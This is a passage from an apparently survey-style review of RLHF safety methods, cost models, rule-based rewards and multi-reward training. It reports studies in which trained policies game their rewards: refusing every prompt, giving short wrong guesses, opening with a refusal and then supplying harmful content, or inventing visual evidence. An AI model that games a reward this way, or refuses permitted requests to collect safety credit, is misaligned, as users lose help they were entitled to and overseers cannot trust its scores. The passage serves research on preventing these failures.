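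The constraint used in training is weaker than this. It measures how much the cost has fallen at each rank, counts any increase as zero, and requires the average reduction to reach a minimum. Suppose the starting model's costs are −2, 0, 1 and 3, and the new policy's are −6, −5, −4 and 8. The reductions are 4, 5, 5 and 0, which average 3.5, so the new policy meets any minimum up to 3.5, even though the cost of its worst answer rose from 3 to 8. The paper acknowledges that the measure does not by itself certify dominance. Developers can put more weight on the highest costs, so that the policy has to improve its worst answers to meet the minimum. In the paper's experiments, the method's answers were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, including on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data.

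A related approach trains the policy on the average of its worst answers, such as the lowest-scoring 10%. This average is called conditional value at risk, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains its use in RLHF. Like the other methods, this approach depends on a learned model to identify the worst answers.

### Methods that claim a guarantee

Safe RLHF measures the average cost on the answers it is training on, and the average for new prompts could be higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF, which keeps some prompts out of training for a final safety test. During training, HC-RLHF applies a stricter limit than the developer asked for, which makes the policy more likely to pass the test.

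The test calculates an upper bound on the average cost, using the mean m and standard deviation s of the costs on n held-out prompts:

upper bound = m + t · s / √n

The value of t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on how much confidence the developer wants. Suppose the limit is zero, the developer wants 90% confidence, and 400 held-out prompts give a mean of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 4. The upper bound is about −0.24, so the policy passes. If the mean were −0.2, the upper bound would be about 0.06, so the algorithm would return "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. The developer could then fall back on the starting model.

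The paper proves that, at 90% confidence, the method returns a policy that breaks the limit at most 10% of the time. The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for a large test, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The paper notes that the second assumption can fail if harmful requests become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection.

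HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to the average score from its learned cost model, so it does not cover that model's errors. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this, because the policy was trained against the same cost model and may have learned to produce answers whose harm that model underestimates. An average cost below zero is also hard to interpret. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons and omits the safe/unsafe terms of Safe RLHF's loss, so a cost of zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

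The experiments give limited support to the statistical claim. In 30 trials at 90% confidence, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, which is roughly the failure rate the theorem allows. The method's own cost model decided whether each policy had failed. In a separate test, GPT-4 compared one HC-RLHF policy with a Safe RLHF policy on 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. This suggests an improvement over Safe RLHF, but it doesn't measure how often either policy gives a harmful answer.

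In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) change both the cost model and the penalty. Their cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, without comparisons between answers. It scores each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). They argue that training on comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero when another answer is safer. A set of k answers has k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k labels, so they expect the comparisons to outweigh the labels. In their example, this happens with five answers.

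The example doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes the safety labels of both answers in every comparison. The number of label terms therefore grows with the number of comparisons. Correcting this changes the safe answer's cost in the example from 0.1 to −0.45, which keeps it on the safe side of zero. Dai and colleagues also tried a plain safety classifier as the cost model, and it reduced harm much less than the cost model trained with their combined loss.

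Pandit and colleagues have better evidence that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to individual words. The model gave a high cost to two answers that their own classifier scored as safe. One told a novelist to call a locksmith, and the other refused to help steal government data and called the idea "dangerous and unethical".

The new penalty has a fixed weight and applies only when the average cost is above the limit:

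average R − λ · max(average C − limit, 0)

If rewards stay between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy provably exceeds the limit by no more than ε. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward. Without this assumption, the minimum λ doubles to 2R_max/ε.

Suppose R_max is 10, the limit is 0.5 and λ is 30, the highest value the team tested. Even with the smaller requirement, the theorem allows an average cost of up to 0.83 on a scale that ends at 1. Training did not use R_max to set λ, so the theorem does not establish how tight the limit was in practice. It also applies only to the policy that maximises the objective exactly, which PPO may not find. The paper states that the method enforces safety on average, not for each answer.

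On 1,000 prompts, the classifier marked 898 of the new policy's answers as safe, but human experts judged 56 of those, or about 6%, to be unsafe. When people compared the policy's answers with those of Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, the policy had a win rate of 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half. With a high penalty (λ = 30), all the answers in the team's test fell within the classifier's safe range, but many had low helpfulness scores.

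### Rules graded by a language model

A cost model leaves much of the safety policy implicit because it learns from people's overall judgements of harm. OpenAI's rule-based rewards use explicit descriptions of what a good answer should contain, much like the rubrics that developers now use for other tasks. Mu and colleagues divided requests into three types. The model should refuse some briefly and politely, refuse requests about self-harm while acknowledging the user's feelings, and fully answer all others, including harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

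For each type, the team wrote propositions that are either true or false of an answer. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it criticises the user, and that it complies with at least part of the request. A language model grades each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature, φ. Other features combine several propositions into classes such as "ideal". Depending on the type of request, there are between 18 and 23 features. The training reward is

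total reward = R(x, y) + w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + w₂ · φ₂(x, y) + …

where R is an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness.

The team fitted the weights to rankings that followed from the rules. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers of different quality: an ideal one, two with faults and one that was unacceptable. The loss for a better answer a and a worse answer b is

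loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of b − total reward of a)

so it is zero only when the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a full answer to a criminal request and 0.5 to a refusal. Without the rules, the loss is 2.5. If the weights add 1.5 for refusing and subtract 1.5 for complying, the totals become 0.5 and 2.0, and the loss is zero. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

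The method needed only 518 answers labelled by researchers, who used them to improve the grader's instructions. The grader had to be a strong model, since the largest one judged 93.63% of propositions correctly and the smallest only 43.78%. Errors can also come from the automatic system that sorted prompts by type. People agreed with about 90% of its decisions that a prompt called for a firm refusal. In the other cases, the rules may have rewarded the wrong kind of answer.

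The team tested the method by comparing three policies: one trained only for helpfulness, one that also used human safety ratings, and one that used rule-based rewards. Researchers graded the answers without knowing which policy had produced them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low if either of them is low.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
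|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

The rule-based policy clearly has a higher F1 score than the one trained on human ratings. Its lead over the helpfulness-only policy is 1.3 points, close to the margin of error. The table may also make the policies look safer than they are. Its standard errors suggest that the first percentage covers answers to all 353 prompts, 283 of which were harmless. The failure rate on dangerous requests alone could be several times higher.

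Another test used only unsafe prompts, taken from real conversations. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that was not part of the training, marked 85.67% of the helpfulness-only policy's answers as safe, compared with 95.19% for the policy trained with rule-based rewards and 98.76% for the one trained on human ratings. F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, so a developer who worries more about unsafe answers might prefer the human ratings.

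The comparison also depends on how well the team collected those ratings. The first version of the policy refused every request, including harmless ones. Only a third of the harmless prompts had come with an example of a bad refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This imbalance caused the problem even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The team added refusals as bad answers to the harmless prompts and trained a second version, which is the one in the table. With rule-based rewards, an unnecessary refusal loses points whenever it appears during training, whether or not the data included a similar example.

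The balance depends on the proportion of prompts that call for refusal as well as on the weights. When the team changed that proportion, the policy moved along the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

### Competing rewards against over-refusal

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should help them tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) question whether it does. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four openly available models, which rarely considered a harmful reading in their reasoning. When a model did, its final answer also tended to become more harmful. Kim and Kumar argue that a model that cannot safely explore a request's possible meanings will refuse ambiguous requests too often.

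SEAR-1.5B is a small model trained with separate rewards for its reasoning and its answer. On harmful prompts, the reasoning earns more as it becomes more harmful, up to a cap of 0.3, and the answer earns more as it becomes safer. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic content classifier, supplies both scores. On harmless prompts, the model earns a reward for helpfulness. Each reward applies only to its own part of the response, because training was unstable when the researchers added the two together. In one example, the model begins to plan how to blackmail someone, then stops and refuses.

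The test score was the quadratic mean of two rates: the share of attacks that the model resisted and the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that it answered. SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained the same way but rewarded only for its final answer. A quadratic mean slightly favours uneven results. A model with rates of 1.0 and 0.8 scores 0.906, while one with 0.9 on both scores 0.900. F1 would reverse that ranking, so the higher combined score alone does not show that SEAR-1.5B balances safety and helpfulness better.

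The researchers also replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text to see whether it would still answer safely. On one set of prompts, SEAR-1.5B's average safety score was 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model rewarded only for its final answer. The Moderation API supplied the safety reward and also graded this test, so the result could partly reflect how well each model had learned to satisfy that classifier.

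## Does scoring several qualities make a reward harder to exploit?

Adding more scores might make a classifier like SEAR-1.5B's harder to exploit, because a trick then has to raise the total. This works only when the trick lowers other scores. Suppose padding an answer raises its helpfulness score by 0.3 but lowers its coherence and correctness scores by 0.2 each. With equal weights, padding lowers the total by 0.1. If padding leaves coherence and correctness unchanged, it raises the total by 0.3.

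### One backbone with two kinds of score

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested scoring several attributes as a defence against reward exploitation. They argue that a policy rewarded for several attributes has to balance them, which leaves it fewer ways to write poor answers that score well. But good attribute ratings are scarce, so multi-attribute models often judge answers less accurately than single-score models do.

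Their reward model, SMORM, puts two linear heads on one backbone. One head gives a single score s, learned from preference pairs. The other gives a list of attribute scores m, learned from ratings r. The loss adds the two usual losses together:

loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)) + ‖m − r‖²

The preference pairs and the rated answers can come from different datasets. Both loss terms update the backbone, whereas ArmoRM keeps its backbone frozen. After training, the reward can be the single score (SMORM-F), the mean attribute score (SMORM-L), or the average of the two (SMORM-M).

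The main test used prompts unlike the reward models' training data. The reward models learned from Skywork80K, a set of preference pairs, and from HelpSteer2 ratings of answers that also appear in Skywork80K. The policy was the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B-it. The team trained it using PPO without a KL penalty on 20,000 prompts from another dataset, Unified-Feedback. For best-of-n, they used another 1,000 Unified-Feedback prompts and raised n from 1 to 405, which increases the KL divergence from 0 to about 5 by the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n.

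A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters then scored the answers. Its training data was all of Unified-Feedback, including the prompts used to train and test the policy, which were new to the reward models under test. This overlap probably made the gold model's scores more accurate, but it is still a learned model of preferences. If people in Unified-Feedback tended to choose longer answers, the gold model would not penalise padding.

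With SMORM, the gold score rose throughout both PPO and best-of-n and ended higher than with any alternative. One alternative combined the scores of a single-score model and a multi-attribute model that were trained separately. In best-of-n, it did worse than a single-score model alone.

Zhang and colleagues blame the weak multi-attribute model. In a related test, a model of the same size trained only on HelpSteer2's ratings scored 55.8 on RewardBench, where random guessing scores about 50. A single-score model trained on 40,000 preference pairs scored 64.2. Joint training raised those scores to 65.4 and 71.0, respectively.

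SMORM-F did about as well as SMORM-M. This is awkward for the original argument, because SMORM-F rewards the policy with only one score. The benefit seems to come from the backbone, which represents answers better after learning to predict ratings. Zhang and colleagues explain the result with a theorem. It assumes that the ratings correlate positively with overall preference and that both heads have reached their best fit. Then, for some constants c and ε,

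mean attribute score ≥ c × single score − ε

If c is 0.5 and ε is 0.3, an answer with a single score of 2 has a mean attribute score of at least 0.7. But the bound applies to the scores the model predicts, not the answer's real quality, so an answer that both heads overrate can also satisfy it.

The risk of reward hacking also depended on the choice of reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, the single-score model showed no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, although SMORM still performed better.

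GPT-4o, which took no part in the training, compared policies whose reward models had learned from Unified-Feedback. It preferred the SMORM-F policy's answer on 75.7% of 500 prompts and the single-score policy's on 23.8%. However, the judging criteria included level of detail, so longer answers may have had an advantage. In the experiment with unfamiliar prompts, the SMORM-F policy's scores from SMORM's attribute head rose on all five attributes, including verbosity.

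### Errors that the scores share

If a shared backbone gives a padded answer and a usefully detailed one almost the same representation, every linear head will score them almost the same.

Ratings of different attributes can also share a bias. Most of ArmoRM's scores rose with verbosity until its developers corrected them, so a longer answer could raise many scores at once. HelpSteer2's overlapping ratings create a similar risk, since a reward model that overrates an answer's helpfulness will probably overrate its correctness too.

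Separate models don't share a backbone, but they can still make the same mistakes. Researchers have studied this with ensembles, groups of reward models that all score the same quality. Coste and colleagues proposed them as a defence in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) summarises the two cautious ways they tried of combining the scores. One takes the lowest score, and the other lowers the reward when the scores vary widely. Neither method can detect a bad answer that every model rates highly.

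*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models outperformed individual ones, but that some kinds of reward hacking survived because all the members made similar errors. The best ensembles combined models with different pretraining seeds, the random numbers that shape a pretraining run, and varying only the fine-tuning seed helped less.

An ensemble takes less compute when its members are separate heads on one shared backbone. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison of this design with LoRA ensembles, in which each member has its own small set of added weights inside the network. The LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better.

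### ODIN's separate length score

A second score can also isolate a bias so that developers can remove it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model one head for quality, Q, and another for length, L. The model learns from ordinary preference pairs, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum Q + L. A further term in the loss separates the heads:

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

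This term is lowest when L correlates perfectly with length and Q does not correlate with length at all. Another term pushes the two heads' weights to be orthogonal, so that the heads use different features of the answer. After training the reward model, the developers discard L and train the policy on Q alone.

On test pairs, Q had a correlation of −0.03 with length. It chose the answer that people preferred in 69.2% of pairs, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Splitting the pairs by length shows that some bias remained.

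| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN's quality head | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, the quality head was still wrong more often than right. This may be because the loss measures correlation across batches of answers to many prompts, whereas each test pair compares two answers to the same prompt.

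ODIN still improved the policies. Chen and colleagues compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths, to control for length. At averages of 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 gave ODIN's policies higher scores than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the team had tuned the ordinary ones more heavily. Eight students also rated answers at three matched lengths and preferred ODIN's at each.

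ODIN removes only the bias that its developers chose to measure. When Zhang and colleagues tested ODIN on unfamiliar prompts, its gold score rose modestly in best-of-n but fell during PPO.

### How policies exploit safety rewards

Refusal is an easy way to exploit a safety reward, because a policy can refuse without understanding the request. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists overly cautious answers as a form of reward hacking.

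The usual remedy for an exploitable reward is to add another objective. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that a policy rewarded only by a safety classifier may learn to refuse everything, so the reward also included helpfulness and a low refusal rate. The result still depends on how the objectives are weighted. In early experiments for *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), safety and over-refusal had about equal weight, and the model swung between refusing harmless requests and complying with unsafe ones. The developers then gave safety a much larger weight.

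Other designs change when each score applies. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) applies a safety score to harmful prompts and a general preference score to harmless and ambiguous ones. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusal than using one preference score for all prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives an answer a high reward only if it is both safe and helpful. A safe alternative counts as helpful, so the policy can earn more by offering one than by simply refusing.

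In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding terms to a safety reward. Their policies were Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, which had to decide whether to answer or refuse a question paired with an image. The team trained them with GRPO under three rewards.

- **The outcome-only reward** gives 3 points for refusing a risky prompt and takes away 3 for answering it. On a benign prompt, it gives 1.5 points for answering and takes away 1.5 for refusing.
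- **The answer-aware reward** cuts these points to between a third and a half of their size and adds up to 3 for words that also appear in a reference answer.
- **The evidence-aware reward** adds points for naming items on a list of the image's contents. It subtracts points for words found in neither that list nor the reference answer.

Under the outcome-only reward, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the probability that a prompt is risky exceeds one third. The main training set had 234 risky prompts and 415 benign ones, so 36% were risky. A policy that ignored both the image and the question would therefore get more reward by refusing every prompt than by answering every prompt.

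Qwen3-VL-235B judged the answers. It is a much larger model from the same family and was not used in this training. It counted an answer as reward hacking if, for example, the policy refused needlessly or gave a generic template.

| Policy size (parameters) | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
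| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The answer-aware reward reduced hacking at every size, probably mostly because matching the reference answer could now earn up to 3 points, while the decision to refuse or answer could earn at most 1. The points for that decision were also smaller than before, but this barely changed the incentive to refuse. On those points alone, refusing had the higher expected score above a 36% chance of risk, instead of 33%.

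Adding the evidence term made hacking more common again. An answer to a benign prompt earned about 0.38 points for naming 5 of the 19 listed items, even if it made no real use of them. With only 320 test prompts, chance could explain the increase at any one size, but the hacking rate rose at all four sizes.

Including ambiguous prompts raised the 2-billion-parameter policy's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward and from 27.7% to 36.7% under the evidence-aware reward. For these prompts, the outcome-only reward gave 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering.

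The averages also hide many individual failures. Under the answer-aware reward, the largest policy improved on its starting model by an average of 0.22 on a ten-point scale, yet 26.4% of its answers were worse, compared with 54.9% under the outcome-only reward. In several settings, hacking was more common among answers that had gained reward than among answers as a whole, which suggests that training created some of the failures.

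Yao and colleagues also describe a policy that answered a chart question correctly but invented the visual evidence. They replaced the keyword check for chart questions with Qwen3-VL-235B's judgement of whether the image supported the answer. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. But the same model supplied part of the training reward and judged the results, so the policy may have learned to satisfy that judge.

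A stress test used a reward that gave 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" and usually subtracted a point for any other answer. Policies trained with GRPO had hacking rates of 48% to 53%, compared with 67% to 68% for RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the others in its group. The test measured how readily each algorithm learns an obvious template, not how often ordinary safety rewards produce one.

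*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained policies against automatic safety judges and measured the results with two reference evaluators. When WildGuard, an open safety classifier, supplied the reward, one reference evaluator flagged more harmful answers as training went on, and the increase was statistically significant in one of two runs. Most of the flagged answers opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content, and the other reference evaluator missed most of them.

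### When extra objectives help

An extra objective is most useful when it penalises a shortcut that the existing reward allows. Lee and colleagues found that a reward that favoured safety and penalised refusal made policies much harder to attack but less helpful. Adding a helpfulness score for benign and general prompts restored helpfulness in a Llama policy and, to a lesser extent, in a Qwen policy. Over-refusal on borderline prompts remained a problem.

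The extra score must also be accurate on the policy's new answers. The weak multi-attribute model and the keyword check were both inaccurate on them, and each made a reward worse. A more accurate score could still add little if it makes the same errors as the others. Lee and colleagues tested two other safety classifiers on harmful answers that their main judge had confidently passed. Each classifier missed about half of them, far more than it would have if its errors were independent of the judge's.

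A formula shows how much shared errors reduce the benefit. Suppose J scores have errors of equal size, with an average correlation of ρ between them. Averaging the scores then reduces the error as much as this number of independent scores would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) estimates that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones.

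Scores can agree and still be wrong if every judge makes the same error. Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot distinguish such an error from real quality using the judges' scores alone. The developer also needs an outside measure, such as a program that checks the answer.

They used this kind of measure on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and the researchers selected one answer per problem using the average score of five judges. The selected answer was correct for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% using one judge at a time. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, so averaging usually selected a wrong answer even when a correct one was available.

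## Can combining sound rewards cause reward hacking by itself?

A training reward can be misleading even when every score in it is accurate. Suppose one program checks without error whether a mathematical answer is correct, and another checks without error whether it follows the required format. The format may be much easier to learn than the mathematics, so the sum of the two scores can rise while the policy solves fewer problems.

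Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, call this failure aggregation-induced reward hacking. It comes from how developers combine the scores, so more accurate scores would not prevent it.

### Different answers with the same total

Yuan and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems. Each answer could earn up to one point on each of three criteria:

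- **Accuracy:** the final answer matches the reference answer.
- **Format:** the response has one tagged block of reasoning and one tagged block for the answer, with nothing outside them.
- **Length:** the response has at most 2,800 tokens. The score falls steadily from there to zero at 3,000 tokens.

The team first gave the criteria equal weights, so the highest possible reward was 3. A wrong answer with the right format and length earned 2 points, while a correct answer that met neither the format nor the length requirement earned only 1.

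Between training steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The sum of the format and length scores therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses also became much shorter, although the length score gives no extra credit below 2,800 tokens, because a short response is the easiest way to finish both blocks in time.

It is hard for a policy to recover from this state. If all eight answers that GRPO samples for a prompt are short, well formatted and wrong, they all score 2. None scores above the group's mean, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

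The team then tested the trained policies on three problem sets, MATH-500, AMC and AIME. The table gives average scores out of 100. Two of the methods, both versions of an earlier technique, DRBO, adjust the weights during training. One favours criteria with low scores, and the other those that have recently improved. The last row shows the team's own method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP).

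| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| DRBO, favouring recent gains | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

The mean in the last column is the equal-weight training reward on a different scale. AMRP has the lowest mean of the four trained policies but the highest accuracy. The untrained model has the lowest mean overall, yet it solves more problems than three of the trained policies. A developer who chose the policy with the highest mean would therefore have picked one that solves fewer problems than the untrained model.

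Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, found a similar loss in three separate training runs. They rewarded a Qwen3-4B model for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. With ordinary GRPO, average accuracy fell from 65.5% to 60.7%, and the average response shrank from 3,165 tokens to 1,568. But when they cut every response off at 2,048 tokens, the trained policy was more accurate than the original model, at 51.1% against 43.8%. The length reward had made the policy more efficient but worse at problems that need long solutions.

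The failure also occurs outside mathematics. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and one for citations. On ELI5, a set of long-form questions, fixed equal weights raised the citation score from 38.87 to 71.71 but lowered correctness from 21.67 to 14.83. In one example of this failure, the passages named the person the question asked for, Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry and never gave his name.

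But equal weights don't always reduce accuracy. They raised it from 8.49 to 15.87 with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, a weaker starting model. The effect also depends on the training algorithm. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with PPO instead of GRPO, equal weights gave an accuracy of 54.34, slightly below the model's 55.92 before this training.

### Why the easier reward wins

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain the failure with a small mathematical model. It has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity, each of which is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions: one that earns nothing, a shortcut that favours the auxiliary reward, and an intended action that favours the primary one.

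The task has two parameters. Compatibility, η, is the probability that an action earns both rewards. The primary success rate, ρ, is the probability that the intended action earns the primary reward when it does not earn both. The shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward, and it earns the primary reward with probability η. The intended action earns the auxiliary reward with probability η and the primary reward with probability η + (1 − η)ρ.

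Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9. The intended action then earns the primary reward with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. Suppose also that the developer really values the primary reward at 0.9 and the auxiliary reward at 0.1.

| | Shortcut | Intended action |
|---|---|---|
| Average primary reward | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Average auxiliary reward | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Sum, used for training | 1.10 | 1.01 |
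| True reward (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.19 | 0.829 |

The shortcut scores 0.09 higher than the intended action on the training reward and 0.639 lower on the true reward. In general, its lead in the sum is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), because the shortcut always earns its reward, whereas the intended action sometimes earns nothing.

Li and colleagues prove that this lead determines the outcome of training. Their theorem covers any rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike, scores one success above none, and scores two at least as high as one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the shortcut towards 1, whatever the policy's starting probabilities. In one simulation with the numbers above, the policy began with a 45% chance of the intended action and a 5% chance of the shortcut. The intended action became more common at first, but the shortcut reached 99%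 after about 10,200 updates.

The theorem describes a policy with three actions and one prompt, and it replaces GRPO's random updates with their average. It therefore predicts the direction of training better than the speed. Training can be extremely slow when η or ρ is close to 1.

### A test with correctness and brevity

To test the prediction, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems. The primary reward was for a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward for a response under 200 tokens. The table shows the results on 1,498 new problems. A problem counts towards pass@4 if at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

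| Training reward | Correct | Under 200 tokens | Sum | pass@4 | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.060 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.702 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal weights | 0.207 | 1.000 | 1.207 | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Brevity credited only if correct | 0.438 | 0.705 | 1.143 | 0.581 | 175 |

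With equal weights, the policy learned to give a bare guess in about nine tokens. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B also guessed when asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, answering 1. The version trained only for correctness worked through the problem and got the right answer, 4. The guessing policy has the highest summed reward in the table, well above that of the policy that solves the most problems.

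All the trained policies beat the untrained model here, unlike in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of training, because responses could have at most 512 tokens and the untrained model averaged 497, so many of its answers were probably cut off. The policy trained only for correctness is a better baseline.

A KL penalty did not solve the problem. With a small penalty (β = 0.01), the policy still gave only short answers, and 20.3% of them were correct. With a large one (β = 1), it barely changed from the starting model and got 5.4% right.

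The team also tried a plainly flawed auxiliary reward that gave a point for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have one. With equal weights, the policy gave negative answers every time, and pass@4 fell to 0.041. This result shows how strongly an easy reward can dominate training, but brevity is the better test of whether combining sound rewards can cause reward hacking.

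### Why lower weights and rescaling may not help

In the small model, training favors the shortcut because a brief wrong answer receives the same summed reward as a long correct one. Reducing the weight on brevity to 0.1 made almost no difference in the table because standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, and two of them are short. With a brevity weight of 0.5, the short answers earn 0.5 and the others earn 0. GRPO rescales these rewards to about 1.73 and −0.58. A weight of 0.001 gives the same rescaled values. Brevity therefore has its full effect on every problem where the policy finds no correct answer, however small its weight.

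In the experiment with negative answers, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected Qwen3-4B, which reached a pass@4 of 0.616, but not Qwen3-1.7B, which reached only 0.040. For Qwen3-1.7B, lower weights only delayed the collapse. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, favours the intended action in the small model whenever the ratio of auxiliary to primary weight is below ρ. Li and colleagues tested it only with equal weights, and it collapsed, so whether it would work with unequal weights remains open.

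*GDPO* (2026) describes a second problem that rescaling causes. Suppose a group has two answers, one of which earns nothing. If the other earns one of two rewards, the rescaled values are −1 and 1. If it earns both, they are still −1 and 1, so training reinforces an answer that earns both rewards no more than one that earns a single reward. In one of the paper's experiments, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps of GRPO.

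GDPO rescales each reward separately before adding them. Several other methods do much the same, for related reasons:

- *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that GRPO favours whichever reward varies most, and tests its remedy on translation and instruction following.
- *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward based on voting among the policy's answers with one based on the policy's own certainty. Without separate rescaling, the certainty reward had about ten times as much influence on each token.
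- *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports that a format reward can reach its maximum early in training and dilute the reward for accuracy.

Rescaling each reward separately prevents one from dominating just because its numbers are larger or more variable, but it does not make a difficult reward easier to earn. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, GDPO with equal weights raised accuracy to 52.54, compared with 37.53 for GRPO. But in Li and colleagues' brevity test, MO-GRPO had a pass@4 of 0.217, about the same as the plain sum.

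### Adjusting the weights during training

AMRP gives more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. For each reward, it calculates a priority. With the settings for mathematics, this is approximately

priority = softplus(5 × (mean of all the averages − this reward's average)) × (1 + standard deviation / average) × softplus(−5 × recent change)

where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth function that is always positive. AMRP then scales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

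Suppose accuracy, format and length are all yes-or-no scores, accuracy averages 0.3, the other two average 0.9, and none has changed recently. Accuracy then gets a weight of about 2.6, and the others get about 0.2 each. A wrong answer with the right format and length now earns 0.4 instead of 2. A correct answer that meets neither requirement earns 2.6 instead of 1.

Fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the two minor requirements were less effective, with an accuracy of 45.92. Under those weights, a wrong answer that meets both minor requirements still gets the same reward as a correct answer that meets neither.

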